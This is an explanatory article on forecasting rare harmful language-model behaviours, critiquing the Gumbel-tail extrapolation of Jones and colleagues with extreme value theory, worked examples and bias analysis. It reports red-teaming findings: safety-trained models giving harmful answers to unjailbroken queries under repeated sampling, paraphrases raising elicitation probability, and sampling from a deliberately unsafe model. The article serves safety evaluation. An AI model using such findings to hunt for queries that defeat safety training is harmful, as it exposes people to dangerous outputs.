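# Fitting the wrong extreme-value family when forecasting rare language model behavior

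## What is being forecast, and why must it be extrapolated?

A language model is a program that writes text one word fragment (a token) at a time. Developers test these models for harmful behavior before release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put a typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behavior that never appeared in the test can therefore appear after release simply because the model handles so many more queries.

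Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast such failures. They measure how close each test query came to producing the behavior, then extend the pattern among the closest few to larger numbers of queries. Extending it requires assuming what shape the pattern takes beyond the test queries. Their main method assumes a shape named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. If the true shape is different, the forecast can be too low or too high.

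### A refusal is a single draw

At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same query can bring a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on the next. Jones and colleagues capture this with the *elicitation probability* of a query x:

p(x) = P(one sampled answer to x shows the target behavior)

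The target behavior is whatever the tester is looking for, such as usable instructions for making chlorine gas. A query that produces this behavior with probability p = 0.001 gets a harmless answer about 999 times in 1,000, so a tester who sees one harmless answer cannot tell whether p is 0.001 or 0.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behavior goes unseen when a model answers each query only once. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful queries, without any jailbreak (a wording designed to get around safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each query, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3%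 and 17.9%. Another language model graded the answers, and its mistakes add up over so many samples. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of queries that had only safe answers. The false alarm rate must be well below that for Olmo's answers, since only 17.9% of its queries were flagged at all, but it could be different for the other models.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models can refuse a prompt in one sample and comply with it in another, and recommends at least three samples per prompt. Three samples will expose many borderline queries, but will miss a query with a 0.001 probability of compliance 99.7% of the time.

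The simplest way to estimate a small p is to count harmful answers among k samples, but this will rarely detect probabilities far below 1/k. If the target is one exact sentence, a tester can multiply the model's own token probabilities for that sentence. This takes little compute and no sampling, but it misses every other wording of the same information. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weight each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

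### Three measures of deployment risk

Suppose a developer tests m queries (the evaluation size) and wants a forecast for n queries (the deployment size), with n much larger than m. Jones and colleagues assume that both sets come from the same distribution of queries and differ only in size. They acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the model break this assumption.

Each deployed query brings its own elicitation probability, p₁ to pₙ. The *worst-query risk* is the largest of them:

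max(p₁, …, pₙ)

It corresponds to the most effective jailbreak that turns up. The *behavior frequency* is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ chosen by the tester:

P(p(x) > τ)

With a high τ, this counts only queries that produce the behavior routinely. The *aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one harmful answer appears when the model answers each of the n queries once:

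1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − pₙ)

In an invented example, five queries have probabilities 0.001, 0.002, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20 of producing a harmful answer. The worst-query risk is 0.20. The behavior frequency is two out of five, or 0.4, at τ = 0.02 and zero at τ = 0.5. The chance that all five answers are harmless is 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 0.75, so the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer, is about 0.25. Most of that risk comes from the 0.20 query, without which the aggregate risk would be about 0.06.

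Risk need not concentrate like this. A thousand queries with p = 0.001 each have a worst-query risk of 0.001 and an aggregate risk of 0.63, and Jones and colleagues found high aggregate risks in cases where no single query was dangerous. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day with p = 10⁻⁶ each, which produce one harmful answer a day on average. Their footnote treats this average as the probability of at least one harmful answer, which would make a failure certain every day, but the actual probability is about 0.63. Adding up the individual probabilities approximates the aggregate risk only when the sum is well below 1.

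### Why the test does not settle the matter

If one query in 100,000 exceeds the chosen threshold τ, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no such query, but a deployment of a million will contain ten on average. A tester who finds none in 1,000 can rule out, at 95% confidence, only frequencies above about 0.003, and a frequency just below that would mean about 3,000 such queries in a million. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives the example of a jailbreak that fails thousands of times in testing and works after a million attempts. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same argument for rare model outputs in general.

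The tested queries also cannot substitute for similar untested ones. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each harmful query 25 times, without trying to make the paraphrases more effective. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had an estimated elicitation probability of about 10⁻⁶, but the estimate for the riskiest paraphrase was 0.19.

So the forecaster needs the distribution of elicitation probabilities across queries, and above all its upper end. Two functions describe that end. For any quantity X measured on a random query, the *survival function* is the probability of exceeding a given value:

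S(x) = P(X > x)

The *tail quantile* Q(n) is the value that a fraction 1/n of queries exceed, so S(Q(n)) = 1/n. The top 1% of queries lie above Q(100), and the top one in a million lie above Q(1,000,000).

Q(n) is roughly the largest value to expect among n queries, and the formula that Angell and colleagues use for the worst query makes "roughly" precise. The chance that the largest of n independent values exceeds x is

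1 − (1 − S(x))ⁿ

The actual maximum exceeds Q(n) with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 0.63 for large n.

Jones and colleagues derive all three risk measures from the tail quantiles of p. They forecast the worst-query risk as Q(n). For the behavior frequency, they find the number n′ at which Q(n′) = τ and report 1/n′. For the aggregate risk, they simulate a deployment, drawing ordinary queries from the test data and the top fraction 1/m from the forecast quantiles.

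Forecasting within the range of the test data doesn't require extreme-value theory. Angell and colleagues split 7,725 paraphrased queries into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment, put the observed frequencies straight into the formula above, and predicted the worst-query risk well. But their deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of their evaluation set. With 1,000 test queries and a million deployed ones, the expected number of test queries above Q(1,000,000) is 0.001, so estimating that quantile requires extrapolating far beyond the test data.

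### Extreme value theory

Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) write in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that where there are no data there is no information, so any statistical guarantee there needs further assumptions. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, supplies fairly mild ones. Its role for maxima is similar to that of the central limit theorem for averages.

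Let Mₙ be the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. As n grows, Mₙ climbs towards the upper end of the distribution, or towards infinity if there is no upper end. To see a stable pattern one has to subtract a suitable number bₙ and divide by a suitable positive number aₙ. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the result. *If* there are sequences aₙ and bₙ for which the distribution of (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ converges to a nondegenerate limit (one that does not put all its weight on a single point), then, up to a shift and a change of units, that limit has the form

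G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)), wherever 1 + ξx > 0

For ξ = 0 the formula turns into its own limit, G(x) = exp(−e^(−x)).

Not every distribution has such a limit. If the tail falls as slowly as 1/log x, for example, no choice of aₙ and bₙ produces one. (All logarithms here are natural.) Engelke and colleagues note that the large majority of well-known distributions do have one.

Everything about the limit except its position and units sits in one number, the *shape parameter* ξ. Its sign separates three families. Positive ξ gives the Fréchet family, which arises from tails that fall like a power of x. Zero gives the Gumbel family, and negative ξ gives the reversed Weibull family, whose members have a finite upper end. Statisticians call the set of distributions whose rescaled maxima converge to a given family its *domain of attraction*. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016)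 gives two standard examples, the Pareto distribution with S(x) = x^(−α), for which ξ = 1/α, and the uniform distribution, which has a finite end. The exponential distribution completes the set:

| Family | Example | ξ | Q(n) | Q(1,000) | Q(1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed Weibull | Uniform between 0 and 1 | −1 | 1 − 1/n | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| Gumbel | Exponential, S(x) = e^(−x) | 0 | log n | 6.9 | 13.8 |
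| Fréchet | Pareto, S(x) = x^(−2) | 1/2 | √n | 31.6 | 1,000 |

For exponential draws, the chance that a single draw is below x + log n is 1 − e^(−x)/n. The chance that all n draws are below it is therefore (1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ, which tends to exp(−e^(−x)) as n grows. This is the Gumbel limit with aₙ = 1 and bₙ = log n.

A thousandfold increase in n doubles the exponential quantile, multiplies the Pareto quantile by about 32, and barely changes the uniform quantile. The Fréchet family is also the one whose moments can be infinite. Belzile, Dutang and colleagues (2022) note in *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* that moments are finite only for orders below 1/ξ, so the variance is infinite once ξ reaches 1/2.

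A distribution with a reversed Weibull limit has a finite upper end, but some distributions with a finite upper end belong to the Gumbel domain instead. Transforming the same data to a different scale can also change which family it belongs to. This matters because Jones and colleagues fit the elicitation score, −log(−log p), rather than p.

### From a threshold to a distant quantile

The single largest value is a poor basis for an estimate, since it ignores every other high value in the sample. A second theorem, due to Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, lets the forecaster use all values above a high threshold u. It covers the same distributions, with the same ξ. For u close enough to the upper end, the excess over u approximately follows the *generalized Pareto distribution*:

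P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), for y ≥ 0

Here σ is a positive scale that depends on u, and the probability is zero wherever the bracket is negative. As ξ approaches zero, the right-hand side becomes exp(−y/σ), the survival function of the exponential distribution. Its logarithm falls in a straight line as y increases, and the Gumbel-tail method fits this line to the ten highest scores.

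To get a quantile from the formula, write 1/n_u for the fraction of all queries above u. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the survival function beyond the threshold:

S(x) ≈ (1/n_u)(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Q(n) is the x at which this equals 1/n. Setting them equal and raising both sides to the power −ξ gives (n/n_u)^ξ = 1 + ξ(x − u)/σ, and therefore

Q(n) ≈ u + σ((n/n_u)^ξ − 1)/ξ, when ξ ≠ 0

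Q(n) ≈ u + σ log(n/n_u), when ξ = 0

The second line is the limit of the first as ξ approaches 0, because (n/n_u)^ξ is then close to 1 + ξ log(n/n_u) and the ξ cancels. With ξ = 0, every tenfold increase in n adds 2.3σ to the quantile. With positive ξ, each tenfold increase adds more than the one before. With negative ξ, each adds less, so the quantile levels off at u − σ/ξ.

Engineers use these formulas routinely, and two worked examples in TU Delft's *GPD*, a textbook chapter, show how much the forecast depends on ξ. The first uses 20 years of buoy records containing 54 wave heights above 2.5 m, with fitted values σ = 0.69 and ξ = −0.27. The wave height expected to be exceeded once in 100 years is then 4.49 m, but setting ξ = 0 and keeping the other values raises it to 6.36 m. The second is an exercise on wind speeds with a threshold of 40 km/h, σ = 4.1 and ξ = 0.3. Its 25-year wind speed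 is 80.7 km/h, while the logarithmic formula for ξ = 0 would give 58.9 km/h. Assuming ξ = 0 therefore makes the forecast too high when the true shape is negative and too low when it is positive.

### What "misspecified" means

A statistical model is *misspecified* when the family of distributions it allows does not contain the true one. More data of the same kind reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, but they need not remove the error that comes from using the wrong family. *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* (2010) cites the standard result that, under certain conditions, maximum likelihood (the usual fitting method) converges to the member of the assumed family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler discrepancy from the true distribution. This discrepancy measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. The closest member by this measure can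 still be far off in the tail, because most of the data used in the fit lie nearer the threshold.

Suppose the excesses over u follow a generalized Pareto distribution with σ = 1 and ξ = 0.3, and a forecaster fits an exponential distribution instead. The maximum-likelihood scale is the average excess, which approaches 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43, as the data accumulate. For a deployment with n/n_u = 10,000, the fitted model gives a Q(n) that is 13.2 above the threshold, while the true value is 49.5 above it. Collecting a hundred times as many excesses over the same threshold would narrow the error bar but leave the forecast at 13.2. With ξ = −0.3, the forecast is too high, at 7.1 when the true value is 3.1.

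More data can also help by letting the forecaster raise the threshold u. If the true shape ξ is zero, the error shrinks as u rises because the excesses come closer to an exponential distribution. If ξ is not zero, the excesses tend to a generalized Pareto distribution with the same ξ, which is not exponential however high the threshold goes.

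## How does the Gumbel-tail method turn ten scores into a forecast?

The Gumbel-tail method sets the shape parameter ξ to zero instead of estimating it, which leaves only the slope and intercept of a straight line to find. Jones and colleagues estimate both from the ten test queries with the highest elicitation scores.

### From answers to scores

The tester first needs an elicitation probability p for every test query. Jones and colleagues measured p in three ways in their misuse experiments, where the target behavior is giving instructions for making a dangerous substance. The first is the probability that the model outputs one fixed sentence containing the instructions. The second supplies the start of that sentence and computes only the probability of its most informative word, such as "bleach" for chlorine gas. This gives higher values with no more computation, but it assumes an attacker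 who can write the opening of the model's answer. The third samples many answers and counts those that contain that word anywhere. It comes closest to measuring how often the model gives the instructions, but it takes so much computation that they used it only in a smaller experiment.

Sampling can also leave a query without a finite score, because the estimate of p is zero if none of its 100 answers shows the behavior. The method needs ten finite scores, so Jones and colleagues drew 500 answers per query for substances where fewer than ten queries had produced the behavior in 100 answers. They suggest reducing computation by abandoning queries that are unlikely to reach the top ten. Angell and colleagues offer their importance sampling as another way to reduce it.

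The next step converts each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p):

| p | −log p | ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | −2.91 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 4.60 |

The conversion keeps the queries in the same order. Any real-valued score ψ, including a forecast one, converts back to a valid probability through p = exp(−e^(−ψ)). A rising straight line fitted to p or log p would eventually predict probabilities above 1.

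### Fitting the line

The tester ranks the scores from the highest, ψ₁, downwards, keeps the top ten, and estimates the survival, S(ψ), of each. Jones and colleagues do not state how they estimated survival, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, report that the published graph matches i/(m + 1) for the i-th highest of m scores. With m = 1,000, the highest score gets a survival of 1/1,001 and the tenth highest about 1/100. The ten points therefore cover only a tenfold range of rarity, and a forecast for a million queries extends the line over a further thousandfold range.

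The assumed relationship is

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Jones and colleagues justify the straight line with extreme value theory and an analogy to the scaling laws of model training. Write yᵢ for log(i/(m + 1)), and ψ̄ and ȳ for the averages over the ten points. Ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors in log survival, then gives

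a = Σ(ψᵢ − ψ̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(ψᵢ − ψ̄)²

b = ȳ − aψ̄

Since S(Q_ψ(n)) = 1/n, the line gives −log n = aQ_ψ(n) + b, and therefore

Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print this last equation as −(log n − b)/a, which reverses the sign of b and does not follow from the previous line of their derivation. Schwarzer and Niekum give it with a plus sign.

The quantity −1/a is the scale σ of the generalized Pareto formula with ξ = 0. To see what the line means for probabilities, convert the quantile back:

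−log Q_p(n) = e^(−Q_ψ(n)) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

Since a is negative, −log Q_p(n) shrinks as a power of n, which is the power law that Jones and colleagues describe. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q_p(n) by the same factor, 10^(1/a).

### A fit by hand

Two points are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a test of about 1,000 queries gives Q_p(100) = 10⁻⁸ and Q_p(1,000) = 10⁻⁶, roughly the tenth highest and the highest probability. The values of −log p are 18.4 and 13.8, so a tenfold increase in n has multiplied −log p by 0.75. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase will do the same:

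| n | −log Q_p(n) | Q_p(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.4 | 10⁻⁸ | test |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 10⁻⁶ | test |
| 10,000 | 10.4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | forecast |
| 100,000 | 7.8 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.8 | 2.9 × 10⁻³ | forecast |

The same multiplication applies to the exponents of ten, which are −8, −6, −4.5, −3.4 and −2.5. The probability rises a hundredfold over the first step but only sevenfold over the last. If it kept rising a hundredfold at each step, it would reach 0.01 at 100,000 queries and 1 at a million.

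The two scores on the line are −2.913 and −2.626, which give a = −8.00 and b = −27.9. For n = 100,000, log n is 11.5, so Q_ψ(n) = −(11.5 − 27.9)/(−8.00) = −2.05, which converts back to a probability of 4.2 × 10⁻⁴. The formula with the reversed sign would give 0.99 at n = 100,000 and also at n = 1,000, where the test value is 10⁻⁶, so the reversed sign is probably a misprint rather than what Jones and colleagues ran.

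Extending the line magnifies the effect of small changes in the test data. If the highest test probability had been 10^(−5.5), about three times its actual value, the factor per tenfold increase would be 0.69 and the forecast for a million queries would be 0.016, more than five times the original forecast. Each score has less influence when the line is fitted to ten points, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are still sensitive to which queries are in the test.

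### Reading off the three risks

For the worst-query risk, the forecast is Q_p(n) itself, or 0.0029 for a million queries in the worked example.

The behavior frequency uses the line in the other direction. The tester converts the threshold τ to a score ψ_τ and reads off its survival:

P(p(x) > τ) ≈ e^(aψ_τ + b)

In the example, about one query in 257,000 exceeds τ = 0.001. For τ = 0.5 the forecast is one in 25 trillion, far beyond the range of a test of 1,000 queries. The threefold change in the highest test probability would make that one in 57 billion, more than 400 times as frequent. The change is so large because an error in the score is multiplied by the slope and then exponentiated. In their misuse tests of this measure, Jones and colleagues used the keyword probabilities, which are large enough for some queries to cross thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9.

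Aggregate risk also depends on the many ordinary queries that the line does not describe, so Jones and colleagues simulate the deployment. For each simulated query, they draw a random number u between 0 and 1 as its position in the distribution. If u is below 1 − 1/m, they take the elicitation probability at that position in the test data. Otherwise they take Q_p(1/(1 − u)) from the fitted line. With m = 1,000, a draw of u = 0.99999 gives Q_p(100,000), or 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ in the example. They then apply the aggregate-risk formula to the simulated queries' probabilities.

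In a simulated deployment of a million queries, about 999,000 probabilities come from the test data and about 1,000 from the line. In the worked example, those 1,000 alone produce an average aggregate risk of about 0.03, ten times the forecast for the worst query.

### Why the fitted line tends to run high

Even when log survival is a straight line, the ten-point fit's forecasts are too high on average. Schwarzer and Niekum worked out how much of this bias comes from each step of the fit.

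Part of the cause is the survival estimate i/(m + 1). It is correct on average for the survival itself, but the regression uses the logarithm, and the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average. The error is largest for the highest score. The formula places the two highest scores log 2, or 0.69, apart in log survival, but their true average separation is 1. The fit therefore pairs the rise in score between them with too small a change in rarity, and the extended line climbs too fast. A related bias arises when economists fit power laws to ranked data, and *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents* (2024) cites Gabaix and Ibragimov's remedy of replacing the rank i with i − 1/2.

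The direction of the regression adds to the problem. Jones and colleagues predict log survival from the score and then solve the equation for the score. Predicting the score directly from log survival would give a different line unless the ten points lay exactly on a line. Its slope would be theirs multiplied by the squared correlation between score and log survival. If the squared correlation is 0.9, their line rises about 11% faster as queries become rarer.

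Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that, for a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast score equals the highest score expected among 4.6n queries instead of n. If the worked line were exactly true and the tester had 1,000 queries, the average forecast for 100,000 queries would correspond to p = 0.0025. The average highest score in such a deployment would correspond to about p = 0.0007 (slightly above Q_p(n), as the highest of n values usually is). The gap widens as n/m grows.

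This upward bias gives little protection against a low forecast in any single case, because ten scores leave a lot of random error. For a test of 44 queries and a deployment of 891, Schwarzer and Niekum's figures imply that the forecast's standard deviation is about three times its bias, so a forecast can easily be too low even when the straight line is correct.

### The log-normal baseline

Jones and colleagues compare their method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all m test scores, using their mean and standard deviation. The simpler method forecasts the worst query's score as the expected maximum of n draws from this distribution, and it forecasts aggregate risk by sampling from the distribution repeatedly. It is called the log-normal method because the scores are normally distributed exactly when −log p is log-normally distributed.

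With this baseline, the many ordinary queries determine the forecast for the most dangerous ones. It also needs a finite score for every query, so Jones and colleagues could not use it in their repeated-sampling experiment, where too many queries had produced no hits.

The normal distribution also extrapolates differently, because its log survival bends downwards as the score rises, making very high scores rarer than a straight line would predict. A normal distribution through the two points of the worked example (the actual baseline would use all the scores) gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ for Q_p(100,000) and 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ for Q_p(1,000,000). A straight line through the same points gives values about three and five times as high, respectively.

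## Does extreme value theory justify the straight line?

In an appendix, Jones and colleagues defend the straight line by comparing a search through many queries to training a language model, and by deriving the line from the tail of the Gumbel distribution. Extreme value theory supports a straight line over a short enough stretch of the tail. But it does not guarantee that the slope stays the same up to a deployment of millions of queries, and it gives no reason to draw the line in ψ rather than on some other scale.

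### The comparison with training

As developers train a language model with more data or computation, its average loss on unseen text falls roughly as a power law. The loss on a piece of text is −log of the probability that the model assigns to it. Jones and colleagues point out that picking the best of n queries is also a kind of optimization, with extra queries in place of extra training. They suggest that −log p for the best query might therefore fall as a power of n, which in terms of the score means

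−log(−log max p) ≈ σ log n + c

If this equation holds, the scores have an exponential tail. The median of the largest of n scores is about Q_ψ(1.44n), so if that median rises in a straight line with log n, the tail quantile does too. But the equation is itself the straight-line claim that needs justifying, so the argument depends entirely on the analogy, which Jones and colleagues offer only as intuition.

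The analogy is loose. Each training step builds on the previous ones, whereas the thousandth random query is no better on average than the first, and the best score so far improves only because there have been more draws. How fast it improves depends on the distribution of scores. The largest of n exponential scores grows like log n, while the largest of n normal scores grows only like √(2 log n). Both come from the same kind of search, so we can't infer the curve just from knowing that a search is taking place.

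### From a Gumbel maximum to the scores

The second argument starts with a variable that has a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β. The chance that it exceeds x is

1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(x−μ)/β), for large x

The logarithm of the right-hand side is −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line in x. Jones and colleagues argue that the scores have a tail of this form even if they are not Gumbel-distributed. If we divide jk queries into j blocks of k, the highest score overall is also the highest of the j block maxima. So if the block maxima have a Gumbel tail, the scores should have one too.

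This works if the block maxima are exactly Gumbel. The chance that a single score is below x is then the k-th root of the Gumbel distribution function, which is another Gumbel distribution function with the same scale. But Jones and colleagues make the claim for maxima that "roughly" follow a Gumbel distribution, and the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem gives only an approximation at any finite k.

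The log-normal baseline assumes normal scores, which belong to the Gumbel domain. If belonging to that domain were enough to make log survival a straight line, the baseline would agree with the Gumbel-tail method. In the worked example, their forecasts for a million queries differ by a factor of about five.

The largest of 1,000 standard normal scores illustrates the source of the disagreement. A Gumbel distribution with location 3.09 and scale 0.297 matches the distribution function of this maximum to within 0.02 everywhere. But it puts the chance of a maximum above 5.14 at 0.001, when the true chance is 0.00014. The absolute error is less than 0.001, but the probability is seven times too high. A forecast for a million queries depends on probabilities this small, because a one-in-a-million query has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in a block of 1,000.

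The theorem provides convergence in distribution, which limits the absolute error but not the relative error. *Improving extreme value statistics* (Shekhawat, 2014) holds n fixed and follows the ratio of the true exceedance probability to the Gumbel approximation far into the tail. The ratio tends to 1 for exponential draws but falls to 0 for normal draws, so for normal draws the approximation eventually overstates the risk by an arbitrarily large factor.

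Larger blocks reduce the error, but sometimes very slowly. For averages, the Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error of the normal approximation under general conditions. Shekhawat notes that maxima have no equally general bound and can converge arbitrarily slowly. For exponential draws, the error shrinks like 1/n, where n is the block size. For normal draws, it shrinks no faster than about 1/log n, according to a 1979 result by Hall cited in *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013). Increasing the block size from 1,000 to a million only halves 1/log n.

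Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation set might be too small to capture the extreme tail, and they suggest testing the fit of each extreme-value family as future work. But even if the scores were correctly found to belong to the Gumbel domain, that would not justify the straight line.

### A slope that can keep changing

A distribution belongs to the Gumbel domain when there is a positive function h for which

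S(t + y·h(t)) / S(t) → e^(−y)

as t approaches the upper end, for every fixed y. Starting from a high score t, log survival is therefore nearly a straight line with slope −1/h(t), over a distance of a few multiples of h(t). Nothing in the condition requires h to be the same at a higher t.

For a smooth distribution with density f, one can take h(t) = S(t)/f(t), the *reciprocal hazard rate*. The hazard rate f/S measures how quickly log survival falls as the score rises. Three distributions in the Gumbel domain behave quite differently:

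- For exponential scores, h is constant, so the line keeps its slope forever.
- For normal scores, h(t) is about 1/t, so log survival gets steeper and bends below any straight line.
- For log-normal scores, h(t) is about t/log t, so log survival gets flatter and bends above any straight line.

"Log-normal scores" here means that log ψ is normally distributed, after adding a constant to ψ if needed to make it positive. Such scores have a much heavier tail than those in the log-normal baseline, where ψ itself is normally distributed.

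Whether the bend matters depends on how far ahead the developer forecasts. If a developer tests larger and larger samples but always forecasts for ten times as many queries, the line becomes accurate for every distribution in the Gumbel domain. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a million reaches further, because it doubles log n. De Valk (2013), in *Approximation of high quantiles from intermediate quantiles*, studies this kind of extrapolation, from a quantile exceeded once in t draws to one exceeded once in t^λ. He writes that the classical limit alone has long been known to be "of limited value" for quantiles so far beyond the data.

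De Valk measures the error in the extrapolated quantile relative to the true increase from the starting quantile. He proves that, for ξ = 0, this relative error can vanish as t grows only if Q(n) grows roughly in proportion to log n. Normal quantiles grow like √(2 log n), so they do not meet this condition. When log n doubles, the true increase is about (√2 − 1)√(2 log t), or 0.41√(2 log t), while the line predicts 0.50√(2 log t). The predicted increase is about 21% too large, and starting from a larger t does not remove this error. For example, from 1,000 to a million queries, the normal quantile rises from 3.09 to 4.75, but the line that touches the curve at 3.09 reaches 5.14.

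Log-normal scores fail the condition in the other direction. Over the same range, the line would capture less than half of the true increase.

*Asymptotic behavior of the extrapolation error associated with the estimation of extreme quantiles* (Albert, Dutfoy and Girard, 2020) examines when the error of an exponential-tail forecast vanishes, and its conditions divide the Gumbel domain into three subsets. On some of these subsets, an estimator designed for power-law tails can have smaller errors than the exponential one, even though the limiting shape is zero. *Extrapolation limits of extreme-value methods for return-levels estimation* uses a similar analysis to derive a rule for how far one can extrapolate without exceeding a given error. For flows of the river Rhône, the permitted range was very short.

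### Local shape

The function h also gives a way to measure the bend. Log survival has slope −1/h(x), so it is straight where h is constant, steepens where h is falling and flattens where h is rising. For smooth distributions, the shape parameter is the limit of the derivative of h:

ξ = lim h′(x), as x approaches the upper end

The *local shape* at sample size n is the same derivative at the tail quantile, before taking the limit:

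ξₙ = h′(Q(n))

Lugrin, Davison and Tawn (2019), in *Penultimate analysis of the conditional multivariate extremes tail model*, work this out for the normal distribution. Since h(x) is about 1/x, its derivative is about −1/x². Putting in Q(n) ≈ √(2 log n) gives

ξₙ ≈ −1/(2 log n)

The limit is zero, but the local shape is negative at every finite n. The table gives values computed from the exact formula for h:

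| Scores | ξ₁₀₀ | ξ at n = 1,000 | ξ at n = 1 million | ξ at n = 1 billion | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Exponential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-normal | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0 |

Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett found in 1928 that a reversed Weibull distribution describes the largest of n normal draws better than the Gumbel distribution does, even though the Gumbel is the limit as n grows. This *penultimate approximation* replaces the limiting shape ξ with the local shape ξₙ. Lugrin and colleagues report that, for a broad class of distributions, this reduces the error from order ξₙ − ξ to order (ξₙ − ξ)². For normal maxima, the error falls from order 1/log n to order 1/(log n)².

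In the example of normal scores, extrapolating from n = 1,000 with the local shape of −0.08 gives a quantile of 4.65 at n = 1 million. The true value is 4.75, so the error is about a quarter of the straight line's.

The local shape can also be positive in the Gumbel domain, as it is for log-normal scores. The stretched exponential tail, S(x) = exp(−x^c), has local shape (1 − c)/(c log n), which is positive when c is below 1. *Metastatistics of Extreme Values and its Application in Hydrology* (2012) recommends a penultimate approximation for this class and cites evidence that daily rainfall has such a tail. Gomes and Pestana showed in 1986 that the effect also occurs in the other domains, according to *The PORTSEA (Portuguese School of Extremes and Applications) and a few personal scientific achievements* (2024), a history of Portuguese work on extremes.

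For a forecaster, the local shape between the test size and the deployment size matters more than the limiting shape. If the scores were log-normal, a shape of about 0.2 would describe them far better than zero at any realistic deployment size. The scores would still belong to the Gumbel domain, and the Gumbel-tail method would still set the shape to zero.

### Changing the scale changes the shape

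Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, fitted an extreme-value distribution to weekly maximum wave heights from the North Sea, and then to their squares, because the drag force on a fixed offshore structure is proportional to the square of wave height. The fitted shape parameter was −0.12 for the heights and 0.11 for the squares, and the 95% intervals did not overlap. The negative value implies that wave height has an upper limit, and the positive value implies that it has none. The estimated 100-year wave was 14.66 m from the heights, but 16.27 m from the squares after converting back to meters.

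The two fitted shapes cannot both be the limiting ones. Wadsworth and colleagues prove that raising a positive quantity to a positive power leaves ξ unchanged if it is zero or negative. For the local shape, however, they find that raising X to the power λ gives

ξₙ(new) = ξₙ(old) + (λ − 1)·h(Q(n))/Q(n)

where h and Q on the right belong to X. Squaring therefore adds h(Q(n))/Q(n). For normal draws at n = 1,000, this moves the local shape from −0.08 to about 0.01, so the square of a normal variable has a nearly straight log survival there.

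Shekhawat shows that a poor choice of scale can cause large errors in extrapolation. In his invented example, a factory makes metal disks whose areas have an exponential distribution, and packs them in boxes of ten. Two analysts examine the largest disk in each of 100 boxes. One fits an extreme-value distribution to the radii, the other to the areas. Both fits are reasonably accurate within the range of the data. At a radius that the largest disk exceeds in one box out of 10,000, the fit to the areas is off by about a quarter, while the fit to the radii gives a probability more than 200 times too low.

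Any continuous distribution has an exactly exponential tail on some scale. One such scale is −log S(x), but calculating it requires knowing the distribution the forecaster is trying to find. Jones and colleagues' choice of ψ is in effect a guess at this scale.

### What the line in ψ assumes about p

Since p cannot exceed 1, it can never have a true Fréchet tail. The conversion to ψ stretches the interval just below 1 out to infinity, so it can change the limiting family in ways that a power cannot. Suppose that ψ has an exponential tail, with S(x) ≈ Ce^(−x/σ). The score exceeds x exactly when −log p is below e^(−x). Writing ε for e^(−x) gives

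P(−log p < ε) ≈ Cε^(1/σ)

When p is close to 1, −log p is nearly equal to 1 − p. The chance that p lies within ε of 1 therefore falls in proportion to ε^(1/σ), so p has a reversed Weibull tail with endpoint 1 and shape −σ. In the worked example, the slope of −8 means σ = 1/8, so halving ε makes queries with p in that range 2⁸, or 256, times rarer.

Other assumptions about ψ translate as follows:

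| Tail of ψ | Chance that −log p is below a small ε | Upper tail of p |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Falls as a power, ε^(1/σ) | Reversed Weibull, end at 1, shape −σ |
| Normal | Falls faster than any power of ε | Gumbel, although p has a finite end at 1 |
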